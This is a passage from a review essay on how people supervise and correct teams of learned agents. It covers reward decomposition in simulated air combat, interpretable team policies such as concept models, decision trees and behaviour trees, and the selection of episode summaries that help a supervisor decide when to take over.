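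In Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator, the command policy earns 1 point when an aircraft under its orders destroys an opponent, and 0.1 for ordering an attack from a good position. Ten such orders earn as much as a kill, so a rising total could mean better shooting or just more time spent lining up shots. Another term is meant to reward efficient use of ammunition, but the formula as printed gives a larger reward for a kill when the aircraft has used up more of its ammunition. That may be a misprint, but plotting the term separately would show which version the aircraft trained on.

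A chart of reward terms can show only the terms the designers wrote. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), simulated aircraft learn to concentrate their fire on one opponent, although the reward has no term for doing so. The paper attributes the tactic to the network's design, the way it assigns roles, and an extra training task on target priorities. A supervisor who wanted to know why four aircraft had converged on one target would find no "concentrate fire" term in the chart. The aircraft also share the reward for combat, so one aircraft's combat score can rise because of something a teammate did.

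*MACIE* (2025) makes the broader objection that reward decomposition doesn't extend naturally to teams, whose rewards can emerge from collective behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a partial remedy that uses the Shapley value, the basis of SHAP scores, to give more of the team's reward to units that contribute more. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) offers another by applying reward decomposition to a cooperative team, though in video encoding. Dividing the reward may show which aircraft helped, but it doesn't explain the formation.

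In air combat, the method has been easier to apply to a single agent. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023), which BAE Systems funded, groups reward terms by meaning and presents two use cases, for AI experts and for other people who need to evaluate or debug an agent. *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat* (2024) also emphasises debugging and refining the agent.

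### MIXTAPE and its state machines

*MIXTAPE* combines several of these methods for teams. Kitware, a US software company, developed it with Penn State University under a US Army technology-transfer contract. The tool trains policies, replays their missions and plots the reward components as a mission unfolds. In a scenario with both combat and navigation goals, for instance, a viewer can see when the units prioritize reaching the objective over fighting. From Kitware's description, the chart seems closer to a record of rewards received than to a forecast of the rewards from two competing actions.

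Kitware plans to support rewards that combine in non-linear ways, which would suit many real missions but make the charts harder to interpret. For example, if a mission counts as a success only when the aircraft both reaches the objective and survives, neither outcome has a value of its own, so the total reward is no longer a sum of separate values.

MIXTAPE can also represent a policy as a deterministic finite automaton, a type of state machine. It has a fixed list of states, and each combination of state and event leads to exactly one next state. A made-up machine for a small team might look like this:

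| Current state | Enemy in range | Half the team lost | Area clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | Engage | Withdraw | Advance |
| Engage | Engage | Withdraw | Advance |
| Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw |

If a team loses half its units and keeps fighting, a supervisor can see that it has departed from the diagram. Kitware says this view was particularly valuable for understanding failures and spotting unexpected behaviour. That is the right use for it, but Kitware doesn't report how many failures it revealed or false alarms it gave.

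False alarms could be common, because learned policies often act with some randomness. A healthy team might engage 90% of the time when it meets an enemy and withdraw otherwise. A deterministic diagram can show only one of these responses, so the team would depart from a diagram that shows engagement in one case out of ten. In the earlier example, acting on every alarm did more harm than good at that false-alarm rate.

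The tool's third view groups units by the internal activity of their networks, but shared inputs could make these groupings misleading, as with the hidden coalitions. Kitware's test scenarios are better than the standard StarCraft ones in that starting positions and unit numbers vary, which should make them much harder to win with a fixed script.

Kitware says MIXTAPE's development includes controlled user studies to assess performance, usability and whether people's trust is appropriate, but it gives no results. The checks it describes concern running the software on high-performance computers and generating maps.

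Checks by developers are evidence for some claims. Anyone can verify that the parts of a reward add up to the total, and a developer who uses a chart to find a bug has shown that the chart can help find bugs. These checks are much weaker evidence that the tool will help a commander. Developers usually know how a replay ends, choose which replays to examine, and understand every reward term because they wrote it, while a commander doesn't yet know whether anything is wrong.

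### Pilots' trust in one aircraft and in a team

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme set out to measure, calibrate, increase and predict people's trust in combat autonomy, using dogfights as the test case. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* reports that the first phase included virtual dogfights with several aircraft, and flight tests that measured pilots' physiology and trust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that the contractor SoarTech developed a way to model and measure that trust and tested an interface that showed pilots how trustworthy the AI was, but gives no results for either.

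The flights that followed involved one AI-controlled aircraft at a time. In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and DARPA continued the demonstrations in 2024. A safety pilot sat in the X-62A, ready to take control. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues in the earlier flights against simulated opponents, but found some differences from the simulator. Officials told Breaking Defense (2024) that the AI had generally performed well, but withheld its win/loss ratio on national security grounds. For judging supervision, it would be more useful to know how often the safety pilots failed to intervene when they should have, and how often they intervened unnecessarily.

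*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports that ACE's measures of trust included how pilots used the AI's interface and where they looked. These measures don't interrupt the pilot, but they are ambiguous. A pilot who keeps checking the display may distrust a good system or may have noticed that the system is failing.

Scielzo and Lin put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with four simulated drone wingmen. On each of four missions, participants had to classify five targets, destroying the real air defences and ignoring the decoys. The drones combined their sensor data into a confidence score, and a score above 80% amounted to a recommendation to attack. Participants could check each drone's own data before deciding, and afterwards they found out whether they had been right.

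The researchers made the scores accurate on some missions and misleading on others. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.82 on missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 on those with mostly bad ones. People followed recommendations less often when most were bad, but they still classified fewer targets and decoys correctly. The analysis doesn't separate following bad advice from rejecting good advice.

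Scielzo and Lin conclude that a system's accuracy at the start of a mission anchors people's trust, and that later changes make no significant difference. This would be worrying for a team that starts well and then fails. But they compared averages for whole missions, and the mission that they say began with three good recommendations had only two bad ones after that. People may have trusted it because it was mostly good. (The paper's table also shows a different pattern of accuracy for two of the four missions than its text does.)

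Participants' trust ratings during missions had no significant relationship with how well they performed. Their scores on a trust questionnaire after each mission did correlate with accuracy (0.41), but better recommendations could have raised both.

This study tested supervision of a team, but the wingmen followed behaviour graphs that the developers had built, not learned policies. The ACE flights tested a learned policy on only one aircraft. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is about several aircraft fighting beyond visual range, so it is a natural place to study supervision of a team that uses learned policies.

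### Seconds to decide

An analyst can pause a replay and compare expected returns for as long as necessary. In Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator, the command policy looks for a good attacking position once an opponent is within 5 km. Two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each close that distance in about 8 seconds, and the slower type can fire its cannon within the first second. Even the more agile type can turn only about 40 degrees in 8 seconds, so an order to escape would probably come too late.

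*Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation* (2026) presents a display that can explain team decisions both in real time and offline. The paper evaluates the explanations for sparsity (how few features they use) and faithfulness to the policy. Neither criterion directly measures how quickly a person can understand an explanation.

In fights this fast, explanations are probably most useful between missions, because a commander who notices a bad order at 5 km has almost no time to correct it. If an analyst finds in replays that the command policy sends aircraft with empty cannons to attack, the designers can add a rule that forbids it.

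## Team policies built so that people can read and correct them

A rule against attacking with an empty cannon fixes one flaw in a policy, but the policy remains unreadable. Some researchers go further and constrain the whole policy so that people can read it from the start. The main experiments from 2019 to 2024 use three designs: neural networks that act through named concepts, decision trees, and behaviour trees found by evolutionary search.

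### Acting through named concepts

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots to play a game of tag. Attackers try to reach a goal, and defenders remove them by getting close, facing them and tagging them. Only the defenders learned. Each defender's network had to estimate five things that the researchers had chosen:

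| Concept | What the network estimates |
|---|---|
| Range | Whether each attacker is close enough to tag |
| Strategy | Whether the attackers are sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random |
| Target | Which attacker to pursue |
| Orientation | The angle to each attacker |
| Position | The distance to each attacker |

The first half of the network turns the robot's observation into these estimates. The second half receives only the estimates and chooses the action. During training, the simulator supplies the true values, and the network pays a penalty for wrong estimates as well as for low rewards. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which uses the same design, has the combined loss as

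$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda \sum_i L_i(c_i, \hat{c}_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ is the estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how much accurate estimates matter.

Zabounidis and colleagues call this a hard model. They also built a soft model with only the first three concepts plus a residual, which is a set of unnamed numbers that passes on other information from the observation.

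To correct a robot while it runs, an expert supervisor overwrites an estimate, and the second half of the network uses the new value. Suppose a defender's estimate is that the attackers are probably sweeping right, but the supervisor can see them on the left. Changing that one value is a much narrower intervention than a takeover, because the robot still chooses where to drive and when to tag. It also takes less skill, since the supervisor doesn't have to drive well. But it can't help a robot that responds badly to a correct estimate. It also requires the supervisor to have better information than the robot, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no better information than their computer.

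| Defenders' win rate | No concepts | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

In simulation, the readable hard model easily beat an ordinary network, but the comparison favored the hard model. The ordinary network never received the true concept values during training, and in the two-against-two game it had settled on driving in circles while constantly trying to tag. The result shows that providing those values helps training, but not whether readability itself reduces performance.

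When the policies were moved from simulation to four small, real wheeled robots without retraining, their estimates became much less accurate. The typical error in the angle to an attacker rose from about 18 degrees to about 107, which is no better than always guessing "straight ahead" if attackers are equally likely to be on any side. Correcting the estimates raised the hard model's wins from 5 to 19 out of 20, the only statistically significant gain from correction.

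An algorithm made these corrections, using the true values at every time step. No person could do the same, because the hard model has 13 concept values per robot in the two-against-two game and 28 in the five-against-five game, or 140 for the team. A person could more plausibly correct the strategy, which stays the same for a whole game. The real robots won 19 games out of 20 when the algorithm corrected everything, and 12 when it corrected everything except the strategy. But when it corrected only range, strategy and target, they won 4, about the same as with no help. Telling robots that the attack is coming from the left seems to help only if they know where the attackers are.

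### What a concept's name can hide

A concept can carry information that its name doesn't suggest. A network could learn to shift a distance estimate from 0.50 to 0.51 whenever a teammate is nearby, and the penalty for the error would be tiny. The supervisor would see an ordinary distance, while the second half of the network responded to the teammate. Overwriting the estimates with true values, as the experiment did, is a rough check for this because it erases any such code. A policy that relied on the code should then do worse. The hard models did slightly better in simulation, which is reassuring, although the benefit of fixing real errors could have masked some loss.

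The residual in a soft model is a bigger problem because nobody can read or correct it. Zabounidis and colleagues tried to keep concept information out of the residual by making it uncorrelated with the concepts, but uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related. Suppose an attacker is equally often on the left (−1), straight ahead (0) or on the right (+1), and a residual is 1 when the attacker is on either side and 0 when it is ahead. The correlation is zero, yet the direction determines the residual. If a supervisor corrects "left" to "ahead", the residual is still 1, which indicates that the attacker is off to one side.

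Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that errors in the residual explain why correction didn't help the soft model on real robots. But a hard model, which has no residual, won only 23% of two-against-two games in simulation when given the same three concepts, compared with 51% for the soft model. Designers who want a fully correctable policy therefore have to think of every important concept in advance.

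### Fitting decision trees to a trained team

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a landmark is more than two metres to the north. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, train a team of neural networks and then fit a tree to each unit's network. Their method builds on VIPER, which fits a tree to a single agent in four repeated steps:

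1. Run the latest tree and record the situations it meets. (The first round uses the network.)
2. Look up what the network would do in each situation.
3. Draw a sample from all the situations so far, favouring those in which a bad action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

The program keeps the best tree from all the rounds. It collects situations with the tree because a tree makes mistakes that the network wouldn't, and has to learn what to do after them. In step 3, each situation $s$ has the weight

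$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return if the network acts and the second term is the expected return from the worst action. If the network can expect 10 points and the worst action would bring 2, the weight is 8. If the worst action would still bring 9.8, the weight is 0.2. The first situation is then 40 times as likely to enter the sample, so the tree spends its few branches on decisions that matter.

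Trees fitted separately for each unit work poorly as a team because each one learns to work with neural networks but then has to work with other trees. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and discards training situations in which too few of the unfinished trees are likely to match their networks. Milani and colleagues tested this in a game in which two defenders must cover two targets against an intruder that doesn't know which target is real. Against a range of opponents, defenders using jointly grown trees succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with 33% for those using separately grown trees.

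The reason was visible in the trees. When the trees were grown jointly, each defender relied mostly on the position of a different target, but when they were grown separately, both defenders relied mostly on the position of the real target. A designer could catch this fault before a mission by comparing the two trees, which would be much harder with two neural networks.

Milani and colleagues limited the trees to six levels and report that they kept at least 75% of the networks' performance in most settings and over 90% in some. These figures are for teams in which one unit used a tree and the others kept their networks. A team made up entirely of trees could lose more, because each tree's mistakes put its teammates in unfamiliar situations. The teams also had only two or three units, and the trees used clearly defined inputs such as relative positions. A tree that tested individual pixels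 from a drone's camera would still show exactly how the unit decides, but a commander couldn't make sense of it.

### Behaviour trees, and a robot swarm with a frisbee

A behaviour tree arranges actions and conditions in order of priority. Here is a made-up one for a search drone:

- Selector
  - Sequence: battery below 20%? → fly home
  - Sequence: person in view? → hover and report
  - Fly the search pattern

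Several times a second, the program works through the tree from the top. Each part returns success, failure or "running". A sequence runs its steps in order until one fails, so the drone flies home only if its battery is low. A selector tries its branches in order until one doesn't fail, so the drone looks for people only if its battery is fine. If the first two branches were swapped, a drone with a nearly empty battery would hover over a casualty until the drone fell. A commander could spot this mistake in the diagram and object.

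Jones, Studley and colleagues proposed behaviour trees for swarms in *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics* because evolved controllers are often hard to understand. Behaviour trees also suit evolutionary search, since a program can swap branches between two trees and the result is still a valid tree.

*Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, by Jones, Winfield and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which nine small robots evolved trees on their own processors for pushing a frisbee across an arena. Software reduced the best tree in simulation from 134 nodes to nine by removing the parts that could have no effect. The researchers could then explain that a robot circles anticlockwise until it sees the frisbee, heads for it, and turns in a way that mostly pushes it in the right direction. They used this understanding to redesign the tree by hand, which improved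 its performance by 10%. This is good evidence that people can correct a learned policy they can read, though the people in this case were its developers.

Reading the nine nodes still didn't explain how the group worked. A lone robot often pushes the frisbee in a circle, but two side by side keep it moving roughly the right way because each one's turns compensate for the other's. Jones and colleagues found this by simulating the pair. They also found that performance rose faster than the number of robots, up to a swarm of seven.

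### Evolving rules for the supervisor

*Evolving behaviour trees for supervisory control of robot swarms* (Hogg, Hauert and colleagues, 2020) describes trees evolved for the supervisor instead of the robots. Ten simulated robots searched a 40-metre square for objectives. The software supervisor received only the robots' average position and the average distance between them. It could tell all of them to disperse or to head in one of eight compass directions. The researchers evolved a separate tree for each of 15 combinations of map and objectives, and rewarded trees that led the robots to objectives quickly.

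One tree, for a map that walls divide into corridors, works like this:

| Order to the swarm | Keep going until |
|---|---|
| West | The average position is more than 2 m north of the start |
| East | The average position is more than 14 m east of the start |
| South | The spread is no more than 15 m |
| West | The search ends |

On the way west, the robots reach a wall and some move north into the top corridor, which shifts their average position north. The order to go east then sends robots along two corridors at once. Hogg and colleagues call this kind of split useful and non-obvious.

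The tree specifies when to send each command and what the supervisor must observe before sending it. People in the swarm-timing experiments had to judge this for themselves. The evolved supervisors scored well above a swarm that simply dispersed, so knowing a swarm's average position and spread can be enough to steer it. But the supervisors were evolved on the same map used to test them, with the objectives in the same places, and a real rescue team couldn't prepare that way.

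In tests on other maps, rules based on the swarm's average position generally transferred better than rules based on its spread, because walls affect spread more. Rules based on average position could still fail. On an open map, the tree in the table never gets past its first order, because nothing pushes the robots north when they reach the western edge. Another tree, which switched direction according to east-west position alone, worked well on both the open map and the corridor map.

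This stall illustrates how readability could help a supervisor decide whether to intervene. On a map of tracks, the supervisor would see a swarm waiting by a wall and might think it was about to move. Hogg and colleagues have software that highlights the active part of the tree as it runs. With it, the supervisor would see that the tree is waiting for the swarm to drift north and, knowing that the map is open, could work out that it won't. The researchers suggest using evolved trees to train human operators, but they haven't tested this on people.

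### Readable design or later explanation

The main argument for readable design is that the explanation can't be wrong about the policy, because it is the policy. An explanation extracted afterwards can be wrong. The simpler model that Zhou and colleagues used to explain their drones, for example, was only a loose fit. MAVIPER's trees could be used as the policy or as an explanation of it. If a drone flies with the tree, the supervisor can read the exact rule behind every action, but if the designers keep the network and only show the supervisor the tree, the explanation will be wrong wherever the two differ.

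However, an exact account of each unit may explain little about the team. A six-level tree has up to 64 endings, and a person can trace any one of them in six tests. Three drones with such trees have up to 262,144 combinations of endings, although many could never occur. The frisbee robots show that reading even nine nodes may not reveal how the group will behave. In *Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution With PPA-style Behavior Trees* (Neupane and Goodrich, 2022), no single agent learned all the necessary subtasks, and the swarm did well only while its agents were still evolving and could change their behaviour quickly. A supervisor who read one agent's tree would understand only part of how the swarm did its job, and that knowledge might soon be out of date.

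Behaviour trees also tend to grow. Hogg and colleagues capped theirs at 35 nodes and published condensed versions without the parts that never became active. Removing those parts is riskier than removing parts that could have no effect, because a branch that stayed inactive on one map might become active on another. Montague, Hart and Paechter evolved a controller in levels, using trees for subtasks as building blocks (*A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control*, 2024). A commander could read the top level and open a subtask only when it looked wrong, provided that the subtask's name accurately described what it did.

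A loss of performance may be worth accepting if readability helps the supervisor enough. Take the earlier example of a team that fails in 10 of 1,000 minutes, and suppose the network's supervisor has only the poor cue, which isn't worth acting on. The team then loses 10 for each failure, or 100 in total. A readable team that fails 25% more often would lose 125 without supervision. But if reading the policy gives its supervisor the better cue, the total loss falls to about 52, including losses from false alarms. The readable team could fail about six times as often as the network before their total losses were equal.

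None of these experiments measured whether reading the policy improves a human supervisor's cue. If it doesn't, the readable team still loses 125, and the commander would be better off with the network.

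## Choosing which episodes to show a supervisor who may take over

A supervisor can also learn about a policy by watching recordings of it before the mission, which lets the designers keep the neural network without losing performance. But there are too many simulated episodes to watch them all, so someone has to pick a few, and a supervisor who sees the wrong ones may never learn where the policy fails. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 29 works on summarising policies, 13 of which show sequences of behaviour. The main experiments on takeover use a single agent, such as one simulated car, so it's unclear how far their results apply to teams.

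### Important moments and critical states

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pick the moments at which the agent's choice of action matters most. With $Q(s,a)$ again standing for the expected return from action $a$ in situation $s$, the importance of a situation is

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This measure is nearly the same as the weight MAVIPER uses to choose training situations for its decision trees. The software runs 50 simulations, keeps the five most important moments, and shows each in a 40-step clip that includes the ten steps after it.

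Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man players of different quality, then showed 40 people clips of two players at a time and asked which should play on their behalf. The odds of picking the better player were 2.4 times as high with clips chosen by their method as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best player with the worst, possibly because the best one took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, a version of the method that avoided similar clips made it easier to tell the two weaker players apart.

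People's confidence was again a poor indicator of how well they did. When they compared the medium player with the best one, they did better with the important moments than with random clips but were no more confident.

The formula has a weakness, which Amir and Amir acknowledge: it depends on the worst action available, even if the agent would never consider it. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead compare the best action with the average one. A situation is critical if

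$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a chosen threshold. Here is a made-up example for a drone with four possible actions:

| Situation | Expected return from each action | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sky, where one action is to dive into the ground | 10, 9, 9, 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Narrow gap | 10, 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 6.75 |

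The first measure rates the two situations as equally important, while the second identifies the gap. Both measures require estimates of expected return, which designers can take from the critic when they prepare a summary.

Both measures also rely on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. A car that hasn't learned that red lights matter won't rate a red light as critical, so the summary won't include one. Huang and colleagues try to use such gaps to guide supervisors. When a supervisor considers a situation critical, they should leave the agent alone if the summary showed it handling something similar, and take over otherwise.

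That rule is hard to apply to a short summary. In their main study, the researchers grouped the 1,000 most critical of 10,000 time steps into ten clusters and showed one from each. A situation may be missing because the agent doesn't recognise the danger or because there wasn't room for it.

### Do critical states change when people take control?

In the first of two experiments by Huang and colleagues, 72 people learned about a policy for Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball, and then said whether they would take control in each of six situations. One group saw only correct critical states, including the paddle returning balls much like those in the test. Almost half of that group still wanted to take control in those test situations, and these choices were classed as false alarms in the experiment. People who knew only that the policy won 95% of its games tended to raise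 even more false alarms.

The second experiment used two learned policies for highway driving. Policy A crashed about once in 700 time steps and policy B about once in 640, but B failed in a few simple traffic scenarios that A could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, random states, or a minute of ordinary driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

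People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). They were also less likely to take control overall, so the summaries didn't simply make everyone more suspicious. The other two groups showed no significant difference between A and B.

This is better evidence than a quiz about the policy because participants answered questions about intervention. But the significant result combines all seven critical situations, and B failed in only some of them. Participants who had decided that B was the worse driver and wanted control everywhere would have produced the same result, with fewer misses but more false alarms. Participants also only said what they would do, and never had to take the wheel.

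### A model of paying to take over

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, design summaries specifically to help a person decide whether to take over from an agent. In their model, the person watches the agent and can take over at any step. Each takeover carries a penalty $c$, and the person's own policy then runs for $h$ steps before the agent gets control back. Both policies stay fixed.

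If $V(s)$ is the most reward that the pair can expect from situation $s$, the standard equation for this kind of choice is

$$V(s) = \max\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big],\;\; -c + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^h V(s_h)\Big]\right\}$$

The first option is to leave the agent alone for one more step, which leads to situation $s'$. The second is to have the person take over for $h$ steps, which incurs a penalty of $c$, yields the reward the person obtains, and returns control to the agent in situation $s_h$. The best rule is to take over whenever the second option has the higher value.

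Suppose an agent is driving a car towards a stationary truck. A crash is a loss of 100, taking over is a loss of 5, and a supervisor who takes over would certainly avoid the truck. The supervisor should leave the agent alone if they know it will brake and take over if they know it won't. If they think the probability that it won't brake is $q$, they should take over when $100q > 5$, that is, when $q$ is above 5%. This is the simple intervention threshold again, with $D = 5$ and $L = 95$.

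The rule therefore depends on what the agent will do next, so a computer needs the agent's policy to calculate it. The policy also matters after the takeover, because one short takeover won't be enough if the agent will steer straight back towards the truck once it regains control.

Such a calculation needs a lot of information. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) computes takeover rules in advance from known equations of motion, known control policies for both the person and the machine, and quadratic cost functions. The method also needs to include the person's tendency to intervene, because an alert operator takes over when the advantage of doing so is still small, while a tired or trusting one waits longer.

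Supervisors of learned policies rarely have the information needed to work out the best rule for when to take over. The designers have the policy, and with a decent model of how the supervisor drives, they could estimate that rule in simulation and turn it into an alarm. But the alarm would cover only failures that occur in the simulator. A supervisor who understands the policy might also recognise a failure that the designers never simulated, which is the main reason to provide a summary.

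### Three scores for a summary

Menkes and colleagues start with a large set of recorded episodes, $D$, and want the best small subset, $S$. They propose three scores, all calculated on a separate set of episodes, $\tilde D$.

The first two use groups of neural networks that estimate the agent's expected returns. One group learns from all the episodes in $D$ and gives estimates $Q_D$. The other learns only from the summary and gives estimates $Q_S$. The variance $\mathrm{Var}$ and the mean $\mathbb{E}$ are taken across the networks in a group:

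$$\text{Score 1} = \frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{i \in \tilde D}\frac{\mathrm{Var}[Q_S(s_i,a_i)]}{\mathrm{Var}[Q_D(s_i,a_i)]} \qquad \text{Score 2} = \frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{i \in \tilde D}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_D(s_i,a_i)] - \mathbb{E}[Q_S(s_i,a_i)]\big)^2$$

A low Score 1 means that networks trained on the summary give mostly similar estimates of the agent's values, so the summary leaves little uncertainty about those values. The estimates could still be wrong. A low Score 2 means that their average is close to the estimate from the full data.

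The third score ignores expected returns. A program learns from the summary to predict the agent's actions, and the score is the average log of the probability $P_S$ that it gives to what the agent actually did:

$$\text{Score 3} = \frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(s,a) \in \tilde D}\log P_S(a \mid s)$$

Higher is better here. Menkes and colleagues suggest this may be closest to how a person uses a summary, by watching and then imitating.

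There are more than eight trillion ways to pick five episodes from 1,000, too many to try them all. Instead, a genetic algorithm, like the one that tuned the base-defence swarm, creates new subsets by combining episodes from pairs of good ones.

Score 3 doesn't entirely fit the paper's purpose. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) tested summaries by asking people to predict an agent's actions in situations they hadn't seen. Menkes and colleagues object that being able to reconstruct a policy everywhere may be the wrong goal for takeover. For example, a car may often change lanes pointlessly on an empty road, but that gives a supervisor no reason to intervene. Yet Score 3 also measures prediction averaged over everything the agent does.

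A made-up example shows when this matters. With summary X, the program gives the agent's actual action a probability of 0.90 in normal driving but only 0.10 where the agent is faulty. With summary Y, the probability is 0.85 in normal driving and 0.90 where the agent is faulty.

| Share of situations in which the agent is faulty | Score 3 for X | Score 3 for Y | Summary chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.65 | −0.15 | Y |
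| 1% | −0.13 | −0.16 | X |

Summary Y is far better for a supervisor in both cases, but the search selects X when the fault is rare, which is when a supervisor is least likely to discover it by watching.

### What 160 people chose

In a pilot, Menkes and colleagues showed people a summary of an agent and asked them to identify the same agent among others. When the summary included collisions, people picked clips with collisions, whatever the car's speed or lane changes. Participants also found seven episodes too long, so the main study used five.

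For that study, the researchers built a car with a known fault. It drove well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy that only accelerated or only slowed down. Each of the 160 participants saw a summary with either a high or a low Score 3. In each of ten questions, they then watched two clips that paused partway through and chose the one in which they would take over.

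In five of the ten questions, the car was about to drive badly in one of the clips, so there was a correct answer. The researchers analyzed only those five. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on them (p = 0.02) and were more likely to identify the left lane as the place to intervene.

This tests almost exactly what a supervisor needs, the ability to tell a failing moment from a normal one. But it leaves out part of the decision. Participants had to take over in one clip of every pair, so someone who would take over constantly and someone who would never do it could get the same score. There was also no penalty for taking over, and participants didn't drive afterwards, so $c$ and $h$ played no part.

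The comparison was also with a worse summary instead of no summary. The Pac-Man study found that badly chosen clips can mislead people, so some of the difference may come from harm done by the low-scoring summary. And the fault was unusually easy to learn, because it depended only on the lane and affected a quarter of the road. Menkes and colleagues tested only Score 3 and call their results initial. (NVIDIA's page for the paper, *Trust me on this* (2024), lists it at two conference workshops.)

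### Text summaries and clips on request

People often prefer a written summary to clips. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 episodes of a simulated agent's behaviour into text and had a large language model describe the agent's habits. The agents had to find a key and open a door in a small grid world. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the summaries were better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for understanding an agent's overall behaviour.

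The text didn't clearly help participants recognise the agent, however. They read the text or watched the clips, then chose the matching agent from three videos. Accuracy didn't differ significantly on any of the three questions, and the small differences didn't all favour the same method. The abstract says the text summaries "match or surpass" the clips, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show the two are equally good. On one question, readers were significantly more confident than viewers but not significantly more accurate.

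Six experts agreed with about 82% of the points in the summaries, counting partial agreement as half. The example summary that Admoni and colleagues print in full refers to 70 episodes when the model had received 50, perhaps because 70 was the step limit. It suggests that the agent has a limited range of vision, although this agent could see every square in front of it. It also describes none of the failures that a supervisor would want to see first, although the agent failed to open the door in 7% of tests.

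*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users request specific clips. For example, a user could ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. The software translates the request into temporal logic, the type of notation the chemical-plant operators used for mission rules, and finds matching clips in under two seconds.

After about ten minutes of training, people without a background in logic answered four of six questions about such requests correctly around 90% of the time. Most of their mistakes came from ignoring conditions on the middle of a clip or confusing a car behind another with a car in front. In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI found faults better with this tool than with a fixed summary.

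When supervisors can request episodes, the selection doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of what is important. In the takeover study, a supervisor who suspected a problem in the left lane could have asked to see episodes there and found the fault almost at once. But a supervisor without that suspicion wouldn't know to ask, so a fixed summary is still useful for suggesting where to look.

### Taking over one unit of a team

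The takeover model has only two policies, the person's and the agent's. In a team, the other units keep running their own policies and react to what the supervisor does with the unit they have taken over. Suppose two drones have learned to search different halves of an area. If the supervisor flies the first one west to check a shed, the second may turn east to compensate and leave a casualty it had nearly reached. The supervisor needs to know how the second drone will respond as well as what the first would have done without the takeover.

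*Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (2024) describes a method that lets one person switch between the members of a team and take over whichever one needs help, while the rest continue with their original policies. Those policies are simple rules, which are easier to predict than a neural network. This helps because successful collaboration can depend on the others behaving as expected.

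Taking over one drone also draws the supervisor's attention away from the others. Suppose each of 20 drones fails in 1% of minutes, and a takeover lasts five minutes. The other 19 will have about 0.95 failures in that time, on average. If the supervisor would otherwise have prevented half of them, and each failure is a loss of 10, the takeover adds an expected loss of nearly 5 on top of $c$.

For a large team, it would make more sense to model the human policy as an order to the whole group, such as to spread out or return. *HECTOR* (2026), a system for supervising potentially dozens of robots, takes this approach by letting its operator add or cancel tasks, change priorities and adjust plans. With group orders, the takeover period $h$ would have to be long enough for the group to settle after an order.

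Another approach is to tell the supervisor which robot to watch. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) uses software that predicts anomalies and alerts a person, who can decide whether to take control. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar method, Fleet-DAgger, which directs attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. *HELP* (2026) has one person watch the robots and another take over by remote control. It claims that the watcher learns "exactly when the model is likely to fail". This seems optimistic, since only a few people in the tunnel experiment noticed a robot repeating its route.

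Alarms for individual robots work well when each robot has its own job. They can miss a failure of coordination, in which every unit behaves normally but the units don't fit together. Clips chosen by importance can miss it for the same reason. Suppose two drones are watching an empty road and should both move to a bridge, which takes two drones to cover:

| Team's expected return | Drone 2 stays | Drone 2 moves |
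|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 stays | 5 | 5 |
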